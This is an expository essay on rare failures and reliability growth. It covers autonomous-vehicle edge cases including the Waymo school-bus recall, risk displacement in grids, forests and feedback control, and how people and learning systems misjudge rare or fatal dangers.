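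Real software may therefore lie between Koopman's two cases, with a few frequent faults and a great many rare ones. Bishop and Bloomfield's *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* cites earlier research suggesting that the logarithms of the failure rates follow a bell curve, and derives a less pessimistic limit from that pattern. But a fault too rare to bother one user can still matter to a large fleet. If a fault occurs on average once in 5,000 years of operation, a million computers running continuously would have about 200 errors a year. The fault would also appear within days, so someone could repair it sooner than if fewer computers were running.

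The number of kinds also depends on how much each repair covers. If developers teach a car to avoid any solid object in its path, for example, they needn't teach it about sofas and ladders separately. Suppose that Koopman's 100,000 kinds fall into 100 families of 1,000, and that repairing any member of a family repairs them all. Each family then produces a surprise once every 100 million miles, as often as each kind does in his easier case, so a billion test miles are enough.

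Koopman similarly recommends in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* that developers generalise from road data to whole classes of unusual situations, and build cars that can recognise unexpected situations and stay safe while uncertain. So a heavy tail of rare situations makes repair hopeless only if each repair covers just the failure that prompted it.

### The chance of never failing again

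Repairs can keep making failures rarer without ever ending them. Suppose a car fails once per million miles at first, and each failure leads to a repair that halves the rate. The average wait is 1 million miles for the first failure, 2 million for the second, 4 million for the third and 512 million for the tenth. These ten waits add up to an expected 1,023 million miles. After the tenth repair, the failure rate is one per 1,024 million miles. The rate never reaches zero, so however many repairs the developers make, another failure will come if the car drives far enough.

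By contrast, a system whose failure rate halves every year has some chance of never failing (14% in the earlier example). Its rate keeps falling while it works correctly, whereas the car's rate falls only after another failure.

In general, a system has a chance of never failing again only if its failure rate adds up to a finite total over all future time. If that total is S and failures are independent, the chance is e^(−S).

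Suppose the expected numbers of failures in successive years are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. They add up to about 1.64, so the system has a 19% chance of never failing. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, so the chance of never failing is zero. The total grows very slowly, reaching about 5.2 after a century and 7.5 after a thousand years. The car whose failure rate halves at each failure is like the second case, because its rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the distance it has driven.

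A program with N perfectly repairable faults can fail at most N times. The limit on its failure rate, N/(e t), adds up to infinity over all time, but the actual rate cannot stay at that limit for ever, because the program eventually runs out of faults.

If some failures, such as random hardware breakdowns, occur at a constant rate that repairs don't reduce, the total number of failures over unlimited time is infinite, however low that rate is. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* describes systems like this, where early failures disappear and leave a constant failure rate.

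Testing can put an upper limit on the chance of failure over a finite period, even when the size of a fault is unknown. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) derives the lowest possible chance of surviving a further period after a given amount of testing. In the simplest example, there is one fault and the further period is as long as the test. If x is the chance that the fault stays hidden through the test, the chance that it stays hidden and then causes a failure in the next period is x(1 − x), which is never more than 25%. But if the further period is much longer than the test, a fault that is triggered rarely enough could stay hidden through the test and still be almost certain to cause a failure later.

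### Estimating the risk from unseen failures

Developers do not know in advance which of Koopman's cases they are in, but their own records can tell them. The British statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a method in 1953 for estimating how often something new will turn up. The Good-Turing estimate uses only the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once:

share of future events that will be of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total events seen.

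Suppose test cars drive 10 million miles and meet 40 dangerous surprises. Twelve kinds recur and account for 34 of them, while the other six are each of a kind seen only once. The fraction seen only once, 6/40, gives an estimate that about 15% of future surprises will be of kinds nobody has seen yet. Repairing all 18 known kinds perfectly would therefore lower the rate from 4 surprises per million miles to about 0.6.

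The method works for the same reason as Bishop and Bloomfield's limit. A kind of failure that occurs at a rate λ has a probability λt e^(−λt) of appearing exactly once during an exposure t. Dividing by t gives λ e^(−λt), its expected contribution to the failure rate that remains after every known kind has been repaired. The number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the miles driven, is therefore an estimate of the remaining rate, even if the total number of kinds is unknown.

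In Koopman's case with 100 kinds of surprise, every kind in the records would probably have appeared more than once after a billion miles. In the case with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the roughly 1,000 surprises recorded would be the only one of their kind. A developer could easily tell from the records which case applied.

To use the estimate while making repairs, testers must keep counting a situation after the car has learned to handle it. Otherwise, every kind of situation would be counted only once. They also need a consistent rule for what counts as the same kind, because finer distinctions produce more kinds seen once and a higher estimate. The estimate assumes that future driving will resemble the test, and it measures how often new kinds of situations will occur, but not how bad they will be. If every kind in the records has appeared at least twice, the estimate is zero, but unseen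 kinds may still exist.

### The fire insurer

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that repairing problems as they arise cannot deal with a long tail. He imagines a fire insurance company with monthly revenue of $2.5 million. Its claims follow a power law, in which the probability density of a claim of size x is proportional to 1/x^k. If k is between 1 and 2, every claim is finite but the average claim is infinite, because the rare, enormous claims outweigh all the others. The company's expected monthly profit is therefore minus infinity.

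The company then begins to prevent the kinds of fire that cost it most. Within a few years it has almost stopped the $5 million claims, which used to come about once a year. Within a few decades it has almost stopped the $25 million claims, which came about once a decade. It has eliminated 95% of its fires, but its expected profit is still minus infinity, because nearly all the expected loss came from fires larger than any it had seen.

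Readers quickly objected that no insurer can lose an infinite amount, because policies have limits. A company that covers $10 billion worth of buildings cannot lose more than $10 billion on them. Any such cap makes the average loss finite, so the company might be profitable even before it prevents any fires. A power law that fits the claims observed so far may also not hold for much larger ones, so someone has to show that it does.

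Wentworth largely accepts this. He says long tails in practice usually come from many unrelated rare events, each with limited consequences. He makes an exception for threats to humanity's survival, where the size of a single event matters most. His practical argument is therefore close to Koopman's.

He applies it to a driverless car with 100 subsystems, any six of which might interact in a new way. He counts 100^6, or a trillion, possible places for a problem. That figure counts the same six subsystems many times in different orders. There are about 1.2 billion different groups of six, which is still too many for engineers to repair one at a time.

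A critic replied that failures aren't likely just because many are possible. The critic argued that a car that is safe on 99% of trips is more likely to fail by mistaking a woman walking beside a bicycle for a woman riding it, which involves one misjudgment rather than six. Wentworth answered that a car with such failures has hardly reached its long tail. A person who misjudges the bicycle can still follow a general rule against hitting things, and Wentworth argued that engineers would need to give the car similar backups before complicated interactions became the main problem.

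Another critic pointed out that the largest technology companies build extremely complex software by releasing it with bugs and fixing them as they appear. Wentworth agreed, but said that this software is useful despite being unreliable, and that if one in a hundred of its bugs had killed someone, lawsuits would have put the companies out of business years ago.

The critic replied more persuasively that usefulness depends on a threshold. A driverless car only has to be good enough that people will accept it, even if it still fails sometimes, and repair may reach that level in some fields but not others. This refutes the general claim that repair cannot handle a long tail. Wentworth is right that repairing failures one by one doesn't work when most of the harm comes from a huge number of unrelated kinds of failure, but he has not shown that this is true of driving or any other activity.

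The argument against relying on repair is strongest where a single failure leaves no opportunity for further repairs. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty software that sent unintended orders to the stock market. Its staff fixed the problem in about 45 minutes, but the losses ended the firm's independence.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo has tried to repair a learned behaviour in robotaxis driving on public roads. Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or extended stop arms, because children may be crossing. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, and public schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student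 was crossing.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025. In December, Waymo announced a voluntary recall of more than 3,000 cars because a defect could make them slow down or stop for a school bus and then pass it while its lights were still flashing. The remedy was a software update, which Waymo said every affected car had received by November.

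The violations continued. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal accident investigator, about an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent a question to one of Waymo's remote assistants, who was in Michigan: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it. The weather was clear, and nobody crashed.

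The school district also tried to help Waymo train its cars to stop, but the attempt did not work, according to a March 2026 *Wired* report cited in Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal check on whether a recall has fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

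The case is strong evidence that a company can identify a dangerous behaviour, send a repair to every car and still see the behaviour again. School buses are large, brightly coloured and on the road every school day, so the heavy tail is a poor excuse for these failures. Koopman would still call encounters with them edge cases, because he defines an edge case as something missing from the training data, even if it is common on the road.

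Koopman suspects that the difficulty comes from end-to-end learning, in which one trained system handles everything from the camera images to the steering. If such a system learns a bad habit, engineers may struggle to work out which new examples would correct it. He presents this as speculation, and NHTSA has not yet established what caused the violations after the update.

The January incident suggests that the violations have more than one cause. The car stopped correctly and sent the right query to a remote assistant, who gave the wrong answer. Better training might have let the software decide without help, but it would not have corrected the assistant's mistake. The school district sees the same violation whether the mistake comes from the software or from the remote assistance meant as a safeguard, but each needs its own repair. A company that counts only violations could conclude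 that a repair had failed when it had removed one of two faults.

These reports also can't show whether the update made violations rarer. Waymo completed the update about three months into the Austin school year, and about nine school months passed between then and the recall query. If, for illustration, there had been 10 violations before the update and 12 after it, most would have come after the repair, but the monthly rate would have fallen by 60%. More cars on the road or closer attention from the schools could also have raised the later count.

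Waymo's record on illegally passing stopped school buses has been encouraging since March, whatever its overall crash record shows. But violations lead to citations only when someone notices and reports them, and the period includes the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses run. A better test would count how many stopped school buses the cars met under each version of the software, and how many they illegally passed.

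## Does preventing small failures make large ones more likely?

Even a repair that works can do harm if it makes a worse failure more likely. Some researchers think safety measures often turn frequent small failures into rare large ones. The usual example is a forest service that puts out every small fire and so lets fuel build up for a big one.

Preventing small failures can increase the share of damage caused by large ones without making large ones more likely. Suppose a forest has 99 fires of 10 hectares and one of 1,000 hectares each year, so the large fire accounts for about half of the burned area. If firefighters stop 90% of the small fires, the large fire's share rises to 91%, but there is still only one large fire a year and the total burned area has fallen by 45%. Prevention has shifted risk from small failures to large ones only if the large ones become more frequent or more harmful.

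### Power grids that grow into their margins

Benjamin Carreras, Vickie Lynch, David Newman and Ian Dobson built a model of a power grid that adapts to its own reliability. Demand varies randomly each day around an average that grows by nearly 2% a year. An overloaded line may fail, which shifts its power onto other lines and can overload them too. If the grid can no longer meet demand, the simulated operators cut off some customers, which counts as a blackout. The owners then strengthen the lines involved.

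*Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, by Newman, Carreras and colleagues, simulates a power grid in which growing demand pushes the system towards overload and upgrades after each blackout pull it back. Some measures made blackouts of every size rarer but left the ratio of large to small ones unchanged. In other cases, preventing small blackouts made large ones more frequent. This can happen when operators become good at relieving a few overloaded lines before any of them fail.

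A much simpler calculation shows why. Suppose demand grows by 2% a year and the owners add capacity only after blackouts: 0.5% after a small one and 4% after a large one. Over many years capacity keeps up with demand, because whenever it falls behind, the grid is more heavily loaded and more frequent blackouts lead to more upgrades. Two small blackouts a year and one large one every four years would add exactly 2% a year. If operators then prevent all the small blackouts, only large ones lead to upgrades, so there must be one every two years for capacity to keep up. The total number of blackouts falls by more than three-quarters, but the number of large ones doubles.

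The owners can avoid this by investing before anything fails. If they added 1% of capacity every year to replace the upgrades that used to follow small blackouts, large blackouts would stay at one every four years. Preventing small blackouts makes large ones more likely here because of the rule that only a blackout leads to investment, but real grid planners also build for forecast demand.

The historical record does not settle how closely real grids resemble the model. Newman and colleagues take the heavy tail of blackout sizes as a sign that grids behave like their model. Some researchers go further and attribute the heavy tail to self-organised criticality, the idea that a system keeps returning on its own to a state in which a small disturbance can set off a cascade of any size. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* examines 19 years of North American data, including 435 blackouts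 in the first 15 years, and disputes that explanation.

Hines, Apt and Talukdar found that large blackouts in the United States did not become rarer between 1984 and 2006, despite efforts to prevent them. The model would predict this, but it would also happen if the efforts were ineffective. Better evidence would be a grid where small blackouts became rarer and large ones then became more frequent.

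### Designs that fit the expected disturbances

Designers can also make a system fragile by tailoring it too closely to the disturbances they expect. Carlson and Doyle illustrate this in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with an imaginary forest on a square grid. A spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it, so the planter leaves gaps as firebreaks. The gaps take up land that could grow timber, so the best plan puts many firebreaks where sparks usually fall and few where they seldom do.

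*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) derives the best size for each patch of trees between firebreaks. In a two-dimensional forest, the area of a patch should be proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the density of sparks there. Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, patches should be 100 times as large.

Suppose the western half of a forest gets 99.9% of the sparks. The table compares a forest planted by this rule with one that has equal patches and the same total length of firebreak.

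| Design | Average loss per spark, sparks as expected | Average loss per spark, sparks spread evenly | Largest fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches of 0.1% of the forest in the west, 10% in the east | 0.11% | 5% | 10% |
| Equal patches of 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% |

The optimised forest limits losses in the west by allowing larger fires in the east. On average, it loses only a third as much as the forest with equal patches, as long as sparks fall where the planter expected. If they start to fall evenly, for example because of a new road through the eastern half, it loses 15 times as much. Even without such a change, one spark in 1,000 burns a tenth of the forest, which cannot happen in the forest with equal patches.

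The optimised design is also sensitive to mistakes, because one tree growing in a firebreak lets a fire through. Carlson and Doyle see the same pattern in computer networks, which cope well with the loss of a router but badly with a bug in the software that all the routers run. They stress that their model does not realistically represent any specific system, including forests.

Newman and colleagues show that a planner can avoid the largest fires while giving up little yield. They changed the planner's goal so that the penalty for a loss grew faster than the loss itself. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the most cautious plan they report made fires that destroy the whole forest impossible and lowered the average yield only from 0.904 to 0.888. The large fires in the original model therefore come mainly from maximizing average yield alone.

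The model also fits real forests poorly. In Newman and colleagues' solution, fires above a given size become about 32 times rarer when that size is multiplied by ten, compared with only about three times rarer in real data. *Re-inventing Willis* adds that Carlson and Doyle's more general version gets its power law of failure sizes by assuming other power laws.

### Bode's integral

For simple feedback systems, engineers have an exact law of this kind. The law concerns sensitivity, written |S|, which compares the effect of a disturbance with the controller on and with it off. If |S| is 0.1 at some frequency, the controller removes 90% of a disturbance at that frequency, and if |S| is 2, the controller doubles it. The American engineer Hendrik Bode found the law for systems that are stable without control, and later researchers extended it to unstable ones. Whatever controller the engineers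 choose,

∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the growth rates of the system's unstable motions),

where the integral covers all frequencies ω from zero to infinity. The right-hand side is zero for a system that is stable without control. Any reduction at some frequencies then comes with an equal amount of amplification at others, measured on a logarithmic scale. For an unstable system, such as a rocket balancing on its exhaust, the amplification outweighs the reduction. Stein (2003) compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never get rid of it.

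A controller reacts to what it has already measured, so its corrections are always slightly late. A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters against a gust that lasts a minute. But if a disturbance reverses direction every tenth of a second, the correction for one push arrives during the opposite push and adds to it. A stronger controller suppresses slow disturbances better, but its late corrections also add more force to fast ones.

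Grauer (2025) sets out the law's conditions in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity*. The system must have one input and one output, and be linear, so that doubling a disturbance doubles its effect. It must not change over time, so the law in this form covers a self-tuning controller only while its gains are fixed. The controlled system must be stable, and its response around the loop must fall at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies.

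When the response falls only as fast as 1/ω, the integral is smaller (Frazzoli 2011, *Lecture 16*), so a controller can reduce disturbances at every frequency. The small plant in the stability proof for adaptive control has this kind of response. Rohrs and his colleagues added short lags to that plant, which bring the trade-off back. Nearly every real machine has such lags in some form.

Stein argues that every real machine has a highest frequency at which engineers can still control it accurately, and that nearly all the amplification has to fit below it. Without that limit, a designer could spread the amplification so thinly over an infinite range of frequencies that nobody would notice. The table shows how much a controller must amplify at least one disturbance above 1 radian per second if it reduces all disturbances below that frequency by the same factor.

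| System | Reduction below 1 rad/s | Highest usable frequency | Least possible peak amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 10 times | 10 rad/s | 1.3 times |
| Stable | 100 times | 10 rad/s | 1.7 times |
| Stable | 10 times | 3 rad/s | 3.2 times |
| Unstable, growth rate 1 per second | 10 times | 10 rad/s | 1.8 times |

The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, was so unstable that an uncorrected pitch error would double in about 0.12 seconds. Stein's calculation, which takes 40 radians per second as the aircraft's highest usable frequency, implies that its controller had to amplify some disturbances by about 1.7 times. A design would have to keep that amplification below about 1.3 to guarantee the usual military safety margin. He recalls that the design teams argued for years about what the others were doing wrong, although the problem was the aircraft itself.

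Grauer checked the calculation against detailed models and confirmed its general conclusion, but he disputes Stein's reasons for choosing 40. For example, the airframe's first bending motions occurred at about 70 radians per second. Putting 70 into Stein's formula gives a peak of nearly 1.4, which is still too high for the guarantee.

Total risk can fall even though Bode's law holds. Engineers can put the amplification at frequencies where disturbances are rare, so that the aircraft shakes less overall. They can also fit faster actuators, which spread the amplification more thinly across frequencies. The amplification causes failures only when disturbances occur at the amplified frequencies and are strong enough to break something. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, found a similar trade-off in networks with linear dynamics, where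 a large network that responds efficiently to signals is also sensitive to small changes in its connections.

### Organisations under cost pressure

In a 1997 paper, *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed that everyday practice in organisations tends to move towards the boundary of safe operation as managers look for ways to cut costs and workers look for ways to save effort. People feel the costs and the workload every day, but they usually cannot see the boundary until they cross it.

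Good safeguards can make it harder to see how close a system is to an accident. Suppose a chemical plant has a dangerous surge in pressure 100 times a year, and three independent safeguards each fail to stop one surge in 100. An accident then happens about once in 10,000 years. If the plant stops maintaining one safeguard, the interval falls to 100 years, but the managers will probably see nothing wrong for decades, which seems to confirm that the maintenance was a waste of money. If they then neglect a second safeguard, they can expect about one accident a year.

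A low rate of minor accidents can give the same false comfort. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A review panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken its improving personal injury rate as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires and explosions. But most personal injuries come from accidents such as falls, which have little to do with what causes fires and explosions. The good injury figures may have made the danger easier to overlook, but preventing falls did not cause the explosion.

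Most of the evidence for Rasmussen's mechanism comes from investigations like this one. Investigators look for eroded margins after a disaster, and nobody does a comparable study of organisations that cut costs and had no accident. The mechanism is plausible and probably common, but these cases can't show how often an improvement in safety leads to a cut in margins, or whether the cut usually outweighs the improvement. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, suggests that an organisation can protect its margins for decades if it has people whose job is to do so.

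### Wildfire suppression

The US government has had a policy of suppressing wildfires since 1910. This could make fires worse in two ways. Fuel that does not burn today can feed a larger fire later. Mild fires are also easier to put out, so the fires that escape suppression are mostly the intense ones.

Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, simulated thousands of fires under different levels of suppression, keeping weather, fuel and ignitions the same. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 4% of the burned area with no suppression and 91% with maximum suppression. Maximum suppression also more than doubled the average share of a fire that burned at high severity.

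Total burned area was smaller with suppression than without it, and most of the change in share came from removing mild fires, so the 91% figure is not strong evidence that risk moved to the large fires. The researchers also set the amount of fuel in each run, so the simulation doesn't test whether suppression causes the fuel build-up that would make later fires larger.

As the simulated climate became drier, burned area doubled every 14 years under maximum suppression and every 39 years without any. Suppression kept the early total low, but it became less effective as more fires grew too intense to stop. The researchers also simulated the opposite policy, in which firefighters concentrated on the more intense fires they could still control and let more of the mild ones burn. Under this policy, the share of each fire that burned at high severity was about 17% lower, on average, than with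 no suppression.

In another simulation, of a Mediterranean landscape, suppression had the opposite effect. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* reports that strong active suppression cut the burned area by up to about 89%, with little difference between climates. The share burned by large fires, 82–85% without suppression, also fell. Large fires start small, so firefighters who arrive early enough can stop them before they grow. Whether suppression concentrates the damage in large fires therefore depends heavily on which fires the modellers assume firefighters can stop.

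Studies of real forests have not yet settled whether suppressing small fires makes large ones more likely. Kreider and colleagues point out that almost no landscape is free of suppression, so researchers have little to compare suppressed landscapes with. According to the review *Novel wildfire regimes under climate change and human activity*, suppression reduced the number of fires and the burned area in some regions, but few researchers have monitored its effects for long. Land managers blame a century of suppression for severe recent fires in California's giant sequoia groves, but Hanson (2026), in *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem, a Solution*, treats that explanation as an assumption to be tested.

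### When large failures fall too

Airlines are the clearest evidence that preventing small failures does not always make large ones more likely. Their engineers and regulators have spent decades correcting minor faults, and the rate of fatal accidents has fallen by more than a third since 2012–2016. Some of their safety measures may have created new risks, but not enough to cancel the gains.

One likely reason is that airlines often correct the cause of a small failure instead of only preventing its effects. A mechanic who finds a short crack and replaces the panel also prevents a long crack. A grid operator who keeps an overloaded line running prevents an immediate blackout, but the line is still too weak for future demand, and its owners have lost a reason to strengthen it. The fire insurer in Wentworth's example would lose some of its warnings if it stopped small fires without removing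 their causes.

Displacement has been proved only for feedback systems that meet Bode's conditions, and the proof concerns frequencies of disturbance, not sizes of failure. For power grids and forests, researchers have shown it only in models, and fairly small changes to the assumptions can remove it. In each case something stays fixed: the value of an integral, the length of firebreak, or a rule that investment follows blackouts. To judge whether a safety measure will backfire, engineers can look for such a constraint. They may be able to change it unless it is a law of physics or mathematics.

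## What can a learner learn from failures it rarely sees or cannot survive?

Mechanics and engineers could correct the causes of small failures in airliners because those failures happened often enough to study. A learner gets much less information about a danger it rarely encounters. If a danger has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of not encountering it in n trials is (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for getting through n uses without a failure. The table gives the results for a danger of one in a thousand.

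| Trials | Chance of never having met the danger |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 4,603 | 1% |

Suppose a danger occurs in one of every 1,000 trials on average, and 1,000 people each make 100 trials and estimate its rate from their own records. About 905 of them never encounter it and estimate zero. About 91 encounter it once and estimate one in 100, which is ten times too high. The estimates average to the true rate even though every one of them is wrong.

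If the danger is fatal, the 95 or so people who encountered it cannot report it. The survivors' records contain no trace of it, just as they would if the danger did not exist, so only someone who also counts the deaths can detect it.

### The curse of rarity

Rare events cause a further problem in machine learning. Developers usually train a neural network on batches of examples. For each example, they compute a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's weights to do better on that example. They then move the weights a little in the average direction for the batch. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that if very few examples bear on safety, noise from all the others obscures what those few contribute to the average.

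Suppose one example in 1,000 is critical, and each critical example pushes a weight up by 1. Each ordinary example pushes the weight up or down by 1 at random, so the ordinary examples cancel out on average. The true average push is 0.001. In a batch of n examples, the random pushes leave an error of about 1/√n in the average, so it takes about a million examples to make the error as small as the true average. If someone could set the ordinary pushes to zero first, about 1,000 examples would be enough. If only one example in a million is critical, the two figures become a trillion and a million.

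Liu and Feng prove a more general result. Let ρ be the share of critical examples. If the ordinary examples contribute nothing on average, and gradients are typically as large on ordinary examples as on critical ones, including the ordinary examples makes the variance of the estimate at least 1/ρ times as large. (The variance is the square of the typical error.)

The two assumptions don't always hold together. Liu and Feng justify the one about size mainly for the start of training, when the weights are still random. But at that stage a car also has a lot to learn from ordinary driving, such as how to stay in its lane. The ordinary gradients would therefore average zero only if the training goal counted only crashes. So the theorem describes training for safety alone better than training a whole driving system.

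Developers could train a network only on critical examples, but they would first have to identify them. According to Liu and Feng, the network needs near misses as well as crashes to learn which actions avoid a crash. Much of a crash recording may also be useless if nothing dangerous happens until another driver swerves. Fatal crashes are also very rare. A car as safe as a human driver would have one about every 100 million miles.

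### Decisions from experience

People also learn about risks from small samples. A parent who looks up the side effects of a childhood vaccine may read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure. A doctor knows the same figure but has probably vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure, and may worry less.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested the effect of this difference in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. They gave 100 students in Israel choices between two lotteries. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press them as often as they liked. Each press showed a payoff drawn according to the hidden odds. These students then chose one button to play for real money. The table shows four of the six problems, with the option that was better on average listed first.

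| Choice | Picked the first option after reading the odds | Picked the first option after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 points for certain, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| An 80% chance of winning 4 points, or 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| A 10% chance of winning 32 points, or 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| A 2.5% chance of winning 32 points, or a 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

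The first problem most resembles a safety decision. In that problem, 36% of the students who had read the odds risked the large loss, compared with 72% of those who had learned from experience.

Most students hadn't pressed the buttons often enough. The median was 15 presses, or about seven for each button, and seven presses miss a 10% event nearly half the time. Across all the problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its odds implied. When the rare outcome was bad, students who had seen it less often than expected chose the option containing it 92% of the time, compared with 50% for those who had seen it at least as often as expected.

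The researchers concluded that psychology needed two theories of risky choice. Prospect theory, the leading account, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight, but these students seemed to give them too little. Fox and Hadar (2006) disagreed in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*. They reanalysed the data using the frequencies each student had actually seen, and found that most choices then fitted prospect theory. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students, asking them to estimate the odds afterwards. The estimates closely matched what the students had seen, with a typical correlation of 0.97. On this account, the students judged their samples well, but were misled because the samples didn't reflect the true odds.

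In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) argue that sampling error does not fully explain why people underweight rare events. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* describes another explanation, in which people recall the moments most like the present one and repeat whatever worked best then. By the 64th round of one game with a rare loss of 10 points, a player who has had no recent loss can draw on about 44 similar moments, while a player who has just had a loss can draw on fewer than five. The second player may well find no other loss among those few moments, and is therefore likely to underestimate the danger shortly after experiencing it.

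Telling people the true odds should help if they only lack data, but they may keep taking the risk if they also discount rare events they have seen. Sampling error alone, however, would be enough to hide a real catastrophe. Hertwig and colleagues counted anything with a probability of up to 20% as rare, while hardly anyone has personally experienced a one-in-a-million event.

### The hot stove effect

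A single bad experience can make a learner avoid something even when it is safe. Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then, as Fujikawa puts it in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, would never jump even on a cold one.

The effect can occur even in a learner that does not dislike risk. Suppose a new method gains 1 point with probability 60% and loses 1 point with probability 40%, while the old method always scores zero. A learner uses the new method until its running total falls below zero, then returns to the old one for good. The chance that the total ever falls below zero is 40/60, so two-thirds of learners give up a method that is better on average. They never find out, because they have stopped collecting evidence about it.

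In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell describes the general mechanism by which a learner's underestimates persist. The learner keeps choosing options it rates too highly, so experience corrects those ratings, but it avoids options it rates too low, so those errors remain. He extends the result to learners that choose a disliked option less often but don't avoid it entirely. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis find a related bias in people who attend to only some features of a situation and so never collect the evidence that the others matter.

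This mechanism makes a learner too cautious about ordinary risks, such as small, frequent losses. But when an option is very good except for a rare catastrophe, the learner overrates it and keeps choosing it, and only the catastrophe would correct the mistake.

In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert report two experiments in which the odds of the risky option changed over time. The typical participant did not learn to avoid risk. People who had just lost on the risky option were more likely to choose it next than people who had just chosen the safe one. A learner that stops sampling the risky option after bad results would learn to avoid risk, but these experiments show that people don't always stop.

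### Learning from samples of one or fewer

Organisations have to learn from events that may have happened only once, or not at all. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how they try to do this. One approach is to study a single event in much more detail, for example by collecting accounts from everyone involved. Another is to consider events that nearly happened or could have happened, such as collisions that aircraft narrowly avoided. This adds cases but relies on people's judgment about what could have happened. According to the paper, members of an organisation need to agree on an interpretation as well as find a correct one, and these aims can conflict. The paper does not claim that the methods reliably produce valid knowledge.

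People can attribute a near miss to either luck or good safeguards, as with those in the US nuclear weapons system. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied which conclusion people tend to draw. They asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, but the mission ended in success, failure, or a near miss in which only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure.

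In another of their experiments, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might wreck it. All of them were told the odds of failure, and some were also told that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three-quarters of those who knew about the earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others. The rover's record would have been a sensible reason for confidence if the odds had been unknown. The participants who knew about it did not think failure was less likely, but they were more comfortable with the same risk.

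These missions were imaginary and had no real consequences, so the results do not show how often working engineers make this mistake. They suggest that collecting near-miss reports is not enough, because people may count the near misses as successes. An organisation can guard against this by asking how likely failure was at the time of the decision, before considering the outcome.

### Traps and regret

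A reinforcement learner is an agent that chooses actions, receives rewards and tries to choose better as it goes. In the theory of such agents, the formal version of a failure that the learner can't survive is a trap, a state from which no later action can restore the rewards the agent could have had.

Theorists usually judge a learner by its regret, which is the total reward the best possible policy would have collected minus the total the learner collected. They typically prove that regret grows more slowly than time. If regret after T steps is about √T, for example, the average loss per step is about 1/√T, which shrinks towards zero. The learner achieves this by trying everything often enough to find out what works, and the loss from each bad trial becomes negligible when averaged over a long enough life.

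This reasoning fails if there is a trap. For example, an agent might be in a corridor where it earns half a point per step. One of two identical doors leads to a room where it would earn 1 point per step forever. The other leads to a room where it would earn nothing and could never leave. If the agent stays in the corridor, it loses half a point per step compared with the best policy. If it picks a door at random, it has a 50% chance of losing a full point per step forever, which is the same loss on average. No learning method can do better without outside information, because the agent can't tell which door is which until it has gone through one.

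The difficulty does not arise in the usual guarantees because they assume that the agent can get back to any state it has left, or that someone resets it after each attempt. These assumptions are reasonable for a video game but not for an aircraft, which a crash can destroy.

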